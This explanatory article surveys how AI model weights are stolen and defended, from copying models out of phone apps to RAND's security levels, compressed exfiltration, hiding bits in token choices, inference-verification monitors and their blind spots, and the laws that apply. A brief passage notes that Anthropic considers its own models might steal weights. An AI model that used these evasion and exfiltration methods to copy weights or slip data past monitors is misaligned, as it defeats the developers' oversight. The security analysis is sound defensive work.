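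The sample was small and favoured apps that were popular or easy to operate, so 62% isn't a reliable estimate for all apps. But it probably understates what a determined thief could do, because the researchers deliberately used simple tools and allowed about two hours per app.

They did not attack anyone with the copied models. Their argument that someone could is plausible, because 872 of the apps had a model for liveness detection, which checks that the camera is pointed at a living person and not a photograph. More than 100 apps offered banking or loans, and some used face recognition to verify applicants' identities. One liveness model appeared in 81 apps, so a trick that worked on it might work on all of them. A bank can still run further checks on its servers, as Apple planned to, but the study didn't test those.

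Competitors can also use a copied model to avoid paying to license or develop one. A licence for an offline face-recognition model cost 50,000 to 200,000 dollars a year. Sun and colleagues estimated that developing one from scratch would cost at least 772,040 dollars, but that figure depends almost entirely on their assumption that it would take five engineers a year, at a total of 725,000 dollars in pay. They also found 60 cases in which different companies' apps contained the same licence, and one licence that twelve companies were using. Some of this sharing may have been legal, but it suggests that some app makers were already using models they hadn't paid for.

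Sun and colleagues warned twelve large companies, and five answered. One hadn't known that its models could leak, and another hadn't realised what a leak could lead to. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models. The fifth, which already encrypted its models, began working on stronger protection.

### Why encrypting the file isn't enough

An app has to decrypt its model to run it, just as an inference server does, so the decrypted weights are in the device's memory at some point. An attacker who owns the phone or computer can usually read that memory, however well the file is encrypted.

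The apps made the models easier to copy than necessary. Of the 15 recovered models that Sun and colleagues list, 12 were still readable when the app had finished with them and was freeing the memory. Erasing the weights first would have shortened the time in which someone could copy them, but it wouldn't have protected them while the model was running.

A lending app encrypted each of its models, packed them into one file and encrypted that file again. The researchers recovered six readable models from its memory, because the app had to remove both layers of encryption before it could check identity cards. A malware detector left its model unencrypted but encrypted the list of more than 1,000 features that the model used as input, so that a thief wouldn't know what data to give it. The detector also had to decrypt the list to use it, and the researchers copied it then.

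Encryption on the brokers' laptops would protect the insurer's claims model from someone who steals a switched-off laptop, but not from the brokers themselves.

### Disguising the weights

Developers can also make the model hard to understand. Some remove layer names, use their own file format or turn the model into ordinary program code. A thief then has to work out the structure before editing the model or training it further. But the thief can still run it, since the disguised version has to give legitimate users the right answers. The Cylance researchers first ran the product's scoring component this way.

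A stronger disguise changes the weights and undoes the change with a small secret step later in the calculation. Suppose the insurer starts from a public model in which two rows of a table are (3, 4) and (12, −5), and training changes the first row to (3.1, 4.0). The insurer then shuffles the rows and multiplies the changed row by a secret factor of 7, so the file contains (21.7, 28.0). The program later divides the result from that row by 7. A thief who copied the file without the factor would get wrong answers.

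Multiplying a row changes its length but not its direction, and the thief can download the public model. He compares directions by calculating the cosine of the angle between two rows:

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The disguised row has a cosine of 0.9999 with (3, 4) and 0.26 with (12, −5), so he knows which row it came from. He then estimates the factor:

$$\frac{21.7\times 3 + 28.0\times 4}{3^2+4^2} \approx 7.08$$

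Dividing by 7.08 gives (3.06, 3.95), which is close to the insurer's real row. The thief's estimate would be much closer in a table with 8,192 weights per row. If the training changes are unrelated to the original row, the remaining error is typically about 1% of the change that training made. The disguise is harder to undo for a model its owner trained from scratch, because the thief has no public version to compare it with.

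### Running part of the model in a protected area

Many phone processors have a protected area with its own memory, which even the operating system can't read. The version on Arm-designed chips is called TrustZone. An app can keep a key there, or run a small program whose data stays hidden from the phone's owner. If the whole model ran inside, the decrypted weights would never appear in ordinary memory. Sun and colleagues considered this kind of hardware the most promising defence.

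The main difficulty is speed, because protected areas have limited computing power and can't easily use the graphics chip. Of the 1,468 apps, 797 (54%) relied on that chip to run their models faster. Designers therefore try to split the work so that the graphics chip does the heavy multiplication and the protected area does the rest.

What such a split hides depends on which side gets the weights. Sun and colleagues mention Slalom, a method for servers that hides each layer's input from the graphics chip. A simplified version works on the spam filter. The protected area takes the features 3 and 1.5, adds the secret numbers 10 and 20, and sends 13 and 21.5 to the graphics chip, which calculates

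$$1.2\times 13 + 1.6\times 21.5 = 50$$

The protected area already holds the result for the secret numbers alone, $1.2\times 10+1.6\times 20=44$. It subtracts 44 and gets 6, the right answer before the final −5. The graphics chip never receives the message's features, but it needs the weights 1.2 and 1.6. This protects a user's data from the owner of a server, but the insurer needs to hide the weights from the laptop's owner.

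The insurer could leave the public model on the graphics chip and put only its adapter, the extra weights from its own training, in the protected area, where it is small enough to run. But for each table, the graphics chip has to send the adapter an input and get a result back, and the attacker controls everything outside the protected area. If he sends a list with a 1 in the first place and zeros everywhere else, the result is the first column of the table of changes. By moving the 1 along one place each time, he can get the whole table after 8,192 inputs, much as Tramèr and colleagues recovered small models by solving equations. To prevent this, the insurer would have to do more of the steps that follow inside the protected area and return only results that are harder to work backwards from, so it would lose some of the speed it gained by splitting the model.

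The attacker also has the device in his hands. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier attacks that used a chip's power consumption, electromagnetic radiation or calculation times to deduce a model's weights. These attacks usually require laboratory equipment and patience, so an attacker is more likely to use them on a valuable model than on a photo filter.

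### A chip that broadcasts its own weights

Protecting a model in hardware also requires trusting whoever made the hardware. Barbaza and colleagues built a radio device with a hardware Trojan, a hidden change to its circuits, that leaks a model over Wi-Fi while the device works normally. The Trojan reads the weights from memory where the chip needs them unencrypted, so encrypting the model file beforehand would not help.

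Every Wi-Fi transmission consists of frames, and each frame begins with a fixed pattern that helps the receiver to synchronise. The Trojan weakens parts of that pattern very slightly to encode one byte. An ordinary receiver still synchronises correctly, while the thief, within Wi-Fi range, measures the differences and collects the bytes. For $N_w$ weights of $p$ bits each and $B$ bytes per frame, the number of frames is

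$$N_f = \frac{N_w \times p}{8B}$$

A model with 5 million weights of 8 bits each takes 5 million frames to leak, or 83 minutes at 1,000 frames a second. Barbaza and colleagues tried four small models for tasks such as recognising objects and hand gestures. They report that even the largest could leak reliably within two hours over a fast, stable connection. The Trojan added about 1% to the circuitry in use on their board.

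Radio noise corrupts some of the bits, so the device sends the weights several times and the thief takes a majority vote. If each bit has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two of three copies are wrong is

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

or 0.03%. The model may not need even that, because most networks still work if a few of their weights are slightly off.

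The researchers demonstrated this under favourable conditions. Their board had no room for an AI chip, so they fed the weights in from outside. The thief also has to know the architecture and, more importantly, needs help from the company that designed or manufactured the chip. That rules out almost every thief in the earlier cases, but not a state that controls a chip factory. A protected area on the same chip might not stop the theft, because the same company would have built it.

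### Language models in phones and browsers

Phones and browsers now contain language models too. Google's Chrome downloads Gemini Nano to computers that can run it, and the model that Apple introduced for its devices in 2025 has about 3 billion parameters. Apple compressed most of them to 2 bits each, which makes the model roughly 750 MB, a hundred times as large as NeuralHash. Owners can still easily copy a model of that size from their own devices, but it is far too big for the protected memory of a typical phone. Leaking it through the hidden Wi-Fi channel would also take almost nine days of continuous transmission at 1,000 frames a second.

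A thief has less reason to want these models for their abilities, because open-weight models of similar size are free to download and the makers keep their best models on servers. The weights are more useful for preparing an attack. Suppose a phone's language model summarises incoming messages and warns of fraud. A fraudster with a copy could calculate a wording that avoids the warning, test it in private and then send it to thousands of people whose phones contain identical weights. The maker can send out a corrected model, as BlackBerry did, but the fraudster gets it at the same time as everyone else.

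Once a thief has copied the model, an update can't recover the claims data it memorised. The insurer would do better to keep the claims model on its own servers and give brokers an ordinary public model for offline use. Brokers would then need a connection to ask about claims, but anyone who took apart their laptops would find only a model that is free to download.

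## Protecting the weights of the largest models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models on servers and let customers send them questions, so customers never receive the weights. A thief has to break into the company or one of its suppliers and then move terabytes of data out unnoticed. But these models are worth far more than a phone's image model and attract thieves with far more money. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* describes what a company would need to keep out each kind of attacker, from a hobbyist to the intelligence service of a major power.

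### Thirty-eight routes and five levels

RAND lists 38 ways attackers could get the weights, sorted into nine groups. It included a method if it found that someone had used that method against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought the method likely to appear soon, or if several of them vouched that it had been used in secret.

| Group | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | the malicious dataset at Hugging Face |
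| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | the stolen key to Cursor's bucket |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | a hidden backdoor in a login product |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | a container registry without a login |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | query-based extraction |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | measuring a chip's electromagnetic radiation |
| Physical access | 7 | a break-in at a data centre |
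| Supply chain | 3 | the outside cloud provider that Fireworks used |
| Human intelligence | 5 | bribing an engineer |

A company can't make up for weak defenses against one group of attack routes by spending more on another. Strict login rules don't help if an employee takes a bribe. Some routes are also cheaper than they sound. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

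RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and abilities. For each class it defines a security level (SL), the protection that would probably stop most of that class's attempts.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | professionals who make a moderate effort or look for easy targets |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
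| SL4 | leading state hacking groups in their standard operations, of which they can run more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | the most capable states in the handful of operations they give top priority |

Employees and criminal gangs share a level because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures differ. The experts also scored how feasible each of the 38 routes was for each class of attacker. Eight were probably out of reach for everyone below the state groups, so a company worried only about criminals can leave those eight unguarded.

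### A hijacked laptop at each level

At SL1, the company requires multi-factor authentication, limits each account to what its owner needs and keeps an access log. An attacker who takes over the laptop of an engineer working on a leading model while the engineer is logged in can still copy whatever the engineer can, perhaps from the laptop's own disk.

At SL2, the company keeps the weights only on servers and tracks every copy on its network. For sensitive steps, the engineer needs a hardware security key, a small device that proves identity. The thief now has to fetch the file from a server through the engineer's account, which leaves a trace that someone might notice in time.

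At SL3, engineers can no longer copy the weights file themselves. They reach the weights only through a program that lets them do their work, such as running or adjusting the model, while reducing the risk of copying. Sensitive operations need approval from more than one person, and software monitors for unusual behaviour. A thief therefore needs a flaw in the access program or an accomplice.

A state may well have such a flaw ready, so the SL4 measures don't rely on software alone. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights, whatever the software on them does. The company also protects the weights while the model runs and delays some operations so that people can review them first. At SL5, all weights except those in live use are on a network with no connection to the outside, and nobody works near them unsupervised. The thief then can't reach the stored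 weights through the laptop and has to get into the building or work through the staff.

RAND asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer failed against one attack in ten, one attack in 100 would get through two layers, one in 10,000 through four, and one in 100 million through eight. These figures are far too optimistic because real layers share weaknesses, such as an administrator who can switch off several of them.

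The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Some also insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, partly because some of the equipment still had to be developed.

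### Capping the data that leaves

A company can use a model's size against a thief by limiting how much data its servers send out. The time a theft takes then follows from three numbers:

$$\text{time to steal} = \frac{\text{size}}{\text{compression factor}\times\text{unnoticed rate}}$$

Suppose, to use invented figures, that an intruder can move 100 GB a day out of the network without anyone noticing. Stealing a 2 TB model would take him 20 days. If he first compressed it sixteenfold, to 125 GB, he would need only 30 hours, so a cap on outgoing data would give the security team much less time to detect the theft.

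The company can't lower the cap on outgoing data to zero because it has to answer its customers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a service with 100 million daily users who each receive about 30 kilobytes of text, or 3 TB a day in total. The paper's example model has 1.8 trillion parameters and fills 3.6 TB, so the service's ordinary answers add up to most of the model's size every day.

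Setting a separate cap for each machine helps. If 1,000 servers shared this traffic equally, each would need to send only 3 GB a day. At that rate, an intruder on one server would need over three years to send out the uncompressed model. An intruder who controlled all 1,000 could send a different part from each and finish in little more than a day.

RAND's experts had a heated debate about bandwidth caps. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to customers, and others thought them both ineffective and damaging. Who is right probably depends on what the company sells. Text needs little bandwidth, so a strict cap affects few customers, but a service that produces video can't keep its traffic low.

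Delaying a thief is valuable even if the theft eventually succeeds, because models become outdated. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival could train an equally good model two years later with an eighth of the computing power. The study also points out that weights are easier to guard than the methods behind them. A company can keep weights on a few servers, whereas a training method is also in documents, conversations and researchers' heads.

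### How far a thief can compress a model

Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, so the compressed model must be fast and still work well. A thief can accept a damaged model and repair it later on his own machines. Brown and colleagues designed a compression method around this difference.

Attackers can compress a model's weights before stealing them by cutting each table of weights into small groups and replacing each group with the closest entry in a list of typical patterns. The compressed file stores the list and, for each group, the number of its entry. Eight weights of 16 bits each take 128 bits, while the number of an entry in a list of 256 takes 8 bits, a sixteenth as much. The list adds little to the file's size because thousands of groups share it. The remaining error can be encoded in the same way, though this takes more bits. After the theft, further training on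 ordinary text repairs part of the damage from compression.

The researchers tested this on two small open-weight models. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives a score of about 25.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | none | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | none | 70.5 |
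| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

Brown and colleagues overstate the result at 1.15 bits when they describe it as sixteenfold compression without a loss of performance. The ratio is closer to fourteen, and the exam score doesn't reflect some of the damage. In a second test, on ordinary web text, the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token fell by about a third. At 2.03 bits it fell by only 5%, so eightfold compression of this model was almost harmless.

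The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at elevenfold compression, but it received only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with a billion for the smaller one. A thief who had gone to the trouble of stealing a leading model could use far more.

They also suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, and that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold. That figure is a conjecture, because they got it by comparing the compressed weights with the originals and didn't test whether the compressed model could still answer questions.

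### What compression does to the time

To estimate the time a theft would take, Brown and colleagues imagine an intruder who already controls the inference servers of a model like GPT-4. The company inspects all outgoing traffic, so the intruder hides the weights in the model's answers to 200,000 accounts that he controls. A tenth of each answer's data carries hidden bits. With these assumptions and 32-fold compression, the theft would take:

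| What each account receives daily | Uncompressed | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| also 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4.4 hours |
| also 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

This is the basis for the claim that compression shortens a theft from months to days. It assumes slightly more compression than the level that lowered the smaller test model's exam score by eight points. With sixteenfold compression, the times in the last column would double.

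The type of output matters even more than compression. A company can therefore separate the machines that hold the language model from those that produce speech, images and video, and let only text pass between them. The first row would then apply again to an intruder on the language model's servers.

The advantage of compression also depends on how closely the company watches. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day. In the case with text and images, the thief then has an 89% chance of finishing unnoticed without compression and a 99.6% chance with it. If the daily chance of detection were 5%, compression would raise the thief's chance from about 0.25% to 83%. The formula doesn't account for a busier thief being easier to notice, or for the computing power needed to compress terabytes on a hijacked server, which someone might also notice.

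The same researchers tried three defences that change the weights. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together, gave some protection, but an attacker could undo the rearrangement for a single layer. They preferred a watermark that records the time and place of each copy, which would help an owner identify the server a thief had used. The watermark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, but a thief who repaired a compressed model would train it on at least forty times as much text. The researchers didn't test the watermark against deliberate removal.

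### Checking a server's answers

An intruder can hide data in text by choosing between words that fit equally well. If the next word could be "big" or "large", the hijacked server writes "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. The sentence looks normal to the customer, but the intruder can recover the bits from the word choices.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes to detect weight theft by repeating the model's calculation on a second, trusted machine. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a seed, a starting number that the second machine can reuse to produce the same ones. In one common method, the server adds a random number to each candidate's score and picks the highest total. Suppose "large" has a score of 2.0 and is given 0.3, while "big" has a score of 1.8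 and is given 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 2.7, so the server should write "big". If the customer received "large", the server didn't follow the method.

Two uncompromised machines don't always produce the same output, because chips round their results slightly differently depending on how many requests they handle at once. A rounding difference can change which candidate token has the highest total when the top two totals are 2.7000 and 2.7001, but not when they are 2.3 and 2.7. An intruder can therefore send bits undetected only where the top two candidates almost tie, which happened for about 2% of tokens in the experiments.

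Checking an answer takes less computing time than producing it, because the trusted machine already has the whole text and can process it in one pass, whereas the server had to generate it token by token. The trusted machine also needs to check only a random sample of answers.

The method assumes that the trusted machine is free of intruders and that the company has a tamper-proof log of every request, answer and seed. It also assumes that the intruder cannot predict which answers the company will check and has no other way to get the weights out, such as encoding data in the timing of answers or stealing a disk.

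For an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, the researchers calculated that an intruder could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing data to carry stolen weights without being detected. This would slow a theft at least 200-fold, from about a day to more than 200 days for a 1 TB model. They based this limit on rounding differences measured on 500 prompts and did not time an actual theft. Slowed by the same factor, the 30-hour theft in the earlier illustration would take 250 days.

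Rinberg and colleagues stress that their system detects theft but doesn't prevent it, and that it can't protect a model on its own. Someone has to act on the alarms, for instance by holding back suspicious answers. The number of false alarms is unclear because the paper gives the rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If the rate is per token, a 500-token answer would set off five false alarms on average at 1%, while only about one such answer in twenty would set off any at 0.01%.

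### A better alarm and what it misses

A follow-up by another team, which shares one author with the first, shows how much detection depends on the rule for raising an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) applied the earlier classification of tokens and raised an alarm at the first token in the most serious category, meaning one that was both unlikely under the seed and outside the model's top candidates. In tests on four models, this rule missed every series of 250 answers that contained the simpler of two attacks, because that attack used only top candidates. It also flagged every harmless series, because honest rounding differences occasionally produced a token outside them. The comparison is a little harsh, since Rinberg and colleagues had left each company to decide how to combine suspicious tokens.

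The new method collects evidence over many answers, like a gambler who bets that the server is dishonest. Suppose 20% of honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch. The evidence starts at 1, triples after each answer with such a mismatch and halves after each answer without one. With an honest server, the average factor is

$$0.2\times 3+0.8\times 0.5=1$$

so the evidence doesn't tend to grow. In a fair game like this, the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most one in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. If an intruder raises the share of suspicious answers to 60%, the evidence typically reaches 200 after about 14 answers.

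The full version runs seven such bets at once and adjusts the stakes. It limits the chance of any false alarm to 1%, as long as the traffic remains similar to the honest traffic used to set it up. In the tests, it raised no false alarms and caught the simpler attack in every series, typically after 6 to 14 answers.

It did worse against an intruder who knows the seed and hides bits only in the closest ties. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model for which Rinberg and colleagues had reported their 200-fold slowdown, it missed this attack at every speed tested, up to 0.03 bits per token. At that speed, leaking the 125 GB compressed model would take about 33 trillion tokens, so the weights are fairly safe. But leaking a 256-bit key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or a few dozen answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that small secrets can still get out, and one of those might open the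 storage that holds the complete weights.

### What the companies say they do

RAND describes its levels as a guide for security teams, not a certification standard, so a company can't show a certificate for SL3. Outsiders depend mainly on what companies write about their own security.

Anthropic has given the most detail about its protections. In May 2025 it put into effect ASL-3, the third level of its own scale, with more than 100 security controls. These include two-person approval for access to weights, a list of programs allowed on employees' computers, and early limits on outgoing bandwidth. The standard was meant to protect against criminal groups and corporate spies, but not the most capable states or the most sophisticated insiders. That makes it closest to RAND's SL3, though the definitions don't match exactly.

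Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the ASL-3 protections still apply to all the company's models, and its security must now cover insiders. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, citing RAND's SL4. The recommendation is a goal, not a claim that Anthropic has reached this level. thezvi argues that the company should try very hard to meet at least the standard it says everyone should have to meet.

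In the most recent outside assessment, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, but they don't name a company or say how they know. The public evidence therefore consists of one company's claim to protection roughly at SL3, with no independent confirmation.

Anthropic now also considers that its own models might steal weights. Its February 2026 risk report lists weight security among its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. A later report also lists it among the measures for blocking harmful actions by the company's models, alongside sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted environment.

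The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could seriously help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. These are targets for future abilities, so they don't show how well Google protects its current models.

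OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets security requirements according to the company's own ratings of a model's abilities. A model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them during development as well. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had started blocking outgoing connections unless someone had explicitly approved them, and that it kept some of its technology on isolated computers.

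### Keeping the weights encrypted while the model runs

A server that uses confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a protected area of its processor, like the one in many phones, so even the machine's administrator can't read them. Nvidia's data-centre chips have offered this since the H100, released in 2022.

The protection depends on a check called attestation. The server's chip signs a description of the software it has loaded, and a separate key service releases the decryption key only if that description matches an approved version. If an intruder has replaced the program that chooses tokens with one that hides data in them, the description no longer matches and the server cannot decrypt the weights.

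RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the best next step, although the technology wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. OpenAI had called for it that May. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design for a confidential computing system in June 2025. Google uses confidential computing to offer its Gemini models on customers' own premises, where the customer controls the building and the machines. None of these announcements means that a company's main service runs on confidential computing.

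Confidential computing doesn't protect the weights if the approved software has a flaw that lets an intruder read them. Someone with physical access to the server may also be able to defeat it. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars to read secret keys from the protected areas of recent server processors. They also used it to fake the attestation for Nvidia's chips. The attacker has to insert a device between the processor and its memory, so data centres still need guards.

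### What the law requires

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that have more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The law doesn't require a particular level of security, but a company that breaks its published promises can face a penalty of up to a million dollars per violation.

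Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government stole a company's best model and no one was known to have been hurt, the company would not have to report the theft under that provision.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators rewrote it to follow the Californian law closely, but gave developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

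The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The code of practice of July 2025 explains how a company can show that it complies. A company that signs the code agrees to keep a register of every place where it stores unreleased weights, to encrypt them in storage and in transit, and to use confidential computing if possible. It must also name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders, and report a theft of weights within five days, even if no one was hurt.

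The code sensibly exempts models less capable than one that anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little from stealing them. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused, but the duty in the Act applies to all four.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can formally request information from a company, including documents about its security, and can fine a company that fails to answer properly up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore check companies' public statements, though outsiders may never see the replies.

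### Whether anyone has stolen a leading closed model

Public reports show no confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The leaks RAND counted began with people who had permission to use the files, and the unfinished weights at Fireworks belonged to its customers.

The known thefts from these companies involved secrets other than model weights. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal OpenAI forum the year before and read employees' discussions of the company's technology, but hadn't reached the systems that held the models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. He had copied the material into a notes program on his work laptop and uploaded it to a personal account. A cap on outgoing data would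 hardly have slowed him, because documents are much smaller than weights.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. RAND notes that most advanced attackers remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. The outsiders who stole NovelAI's model revealed the theft by sharing it, but a state that wanted to use a stolen model, or study it for weaknesses, would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

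## Why models are often guarded less well than other software

A default setting or a credential was at fault in most of the best-documented thefts and exposures of models.

| Case | Where the model was | Way in | Default setting or credential | What intruders or researchers reached | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray clusters, 2023–2025 | training clusters | a job interface without a login | default setting | computing time and credentials, with models within reach | a security company investigated |
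| Ollama servers | inference servers | owners opened them to the internet | default setting (no login) | models that anyone could copy | researchers' scans |
| Container registries | registries on public addresses | no login | default setting | 1,453 models | researchers' scans |
| Vertex AI service agents | cloud platform | a job ran under a more powerful account | default setting | models in the researchers' own project | researchers' tests |
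| DeepSeek, 2025 | not in the open database, which held logs | no password | probably a default setting | chat histories and keys | researchers looked for open systems |
| Microsoft's shared link, 2020–2023 | storage account | a link that opened too much | credential | 38 TB of private files | researchers found the link |
| Fireworks, early October 2026 | hosting company | misuse of internal credentials | credential | customers' keys, datasets and unfinished weights | Fireworks found the misuse |
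| Hugging Face, July 2026 | hosting company | a malicious dataset | a software flaw, then credentials | internal datasets and credentials | the company's own alerts |
| NovelAI, 2022 | code repository and other storage | unknown | unknown | the model and source code | the company announced a break-in, and copies spread |
| LLaMA, 2023, and Mistral, 2024 | recipients' computers | someone with permission passed the file on | neither | the model | copies appeared online |
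| Cylance, 2019, and NeuralHash, 2021 | customers' devices | taking the product apart | neither | the model | the people who did it published their findings |

Default settings may matter less than they appear to in this list. Security researchers uncovered all five of those cases because they can scan for open servers and test a platform from their own account, but they can't watch a thief log in to someone else's company with a stolen password. The NovelAI break-in is the only case in which outsiders have been shown to have obtained a complete model.

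### What the surveys asked

These cases show that companies lose control of their models, but companies lose control of other assets too. To find out whether they guard models less well, an auditor would have to ask the same questions about each kind of asset. At the insurer, the auditor could ask who can read the claims model, the website's source code and the customer database, whether anyone logs access to each one, who is responsible for it and how many forgotten copies exist. If the model came out worst at most of several hundred companies, the claim would be well supported. Surveys have mostly covered AI alone, and often attacks other than theft.

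Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) and concluded that practitioners lacked the means to protect machine-learning systems or to detect and respond to attacks on them. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020), the interviewees were engineers who built the systems and staff who handled security incidents, all at organisations with mature machine-learning development. Less experienced organisations were presumably even less prepared.

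But the interviews were about attacks specific to machine learning. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) reports that the organisations worried most about poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. Most of them concentrated on traditional software security, which should, if anything, have helped them against file theft, since copying a file from a badly protected server is a traditional attack. The interviews are also old. MITRE has since built the shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning that Kumar and colleagues called for.

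Boenisch and colleagues later surveyed practitioners and found that they knew little about threats to security and privacy, because they put getting the system to work first. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports that the survey had 72 participants, though the number appears elsewhere as 83. *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, also a survey of practitioners, concluded that security incidents involving machine learning were less common than ordinary ones. Models may have been well protected, but there were also fewer of them to attack in 2022, and some victims may not have noticed the attacks.

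More recent figures come from IBM's annual study of data breaches. IBM, which sells security products, pays for the study and analyses data collected by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) covered 600 organisations. About 78 of them (13%) reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. The next year's study covered 602 organisations, and more than 20% had such a breach, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of the affected organisations lacked proper controls, and that only 40% of all the organisations used access controls on AI models and data.

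Few of these incidents may have involved a model that could be stolen from the victim. In 2025, only 26% of them (about 20 organisations) involved a model that the organisation had trained itself. In another 29%, an outside vendor ran the AI as an online service. IBM's list of incident types includes poisoning and attempts to fool a model, but not theft of the model file.

The 2026 figures do suggest that access controls help. If 120 organisations had an AI-related breach and 8% of those had proper controls, that makes about 10. Among all 602 organisations, about 241 used access controls on their models and data. The rates of AI-related breaches with and without controls would then be

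$$\frac{10}{241}\approx 4\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{110}{361}\approx 30\%$$

The real difference is probably smaller. IBM may have used a stricter standard in asking about "proper" controls, and a company that has just suffered a breach is likely to judge its own controls harshly. The study also covered only organisations that had suffered some kind of breach, so it left out careful companies that had none. Above all, IBM gives no matching figure for source code or customer databases, so neither the 97% nor the 92% can show that models are worse protected.

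### Models next to ordinary data

IBM's reports contain a few direct comparisons between incidents with and without AI. The cost figures come from *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic* (Joos, 2026).

| | Incidents involving AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify and contain (2025) | 247 days | 241 days for all breaches |
| Found by the victim's own security team (2025) | 57% | 50% of all breaches |
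| Intellectual property among the data taken (2025) | 40% | 33% of all breaches |
| Average cost (2026) | $5.33 million | $4.70 million without AI |

The three rows for 2025 concern "shadow AI", tools that employees use without their employer's approval. These incidents should be especially hard for security teams to notice, yet the teams took only six days longer to deal with them and found a larger share themselves. That counts against the claim, although incidents that nobody noticed can't appear in the data. The difference in cost is larger, but it measures the damage from a breach, not how well the systems were protected.

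Companies also protect ordinary data poorly. Only 37% of the organisations in IBM's 2026 study encrypted sensitive data both in storage and on the network, while 53% did not and 10% weren't sure, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). Intruders got customer data in 52% of the breaches and intellectual property, which could include models, in 32%. The difference probably reflects what thieves can sell as much as what companies protect.

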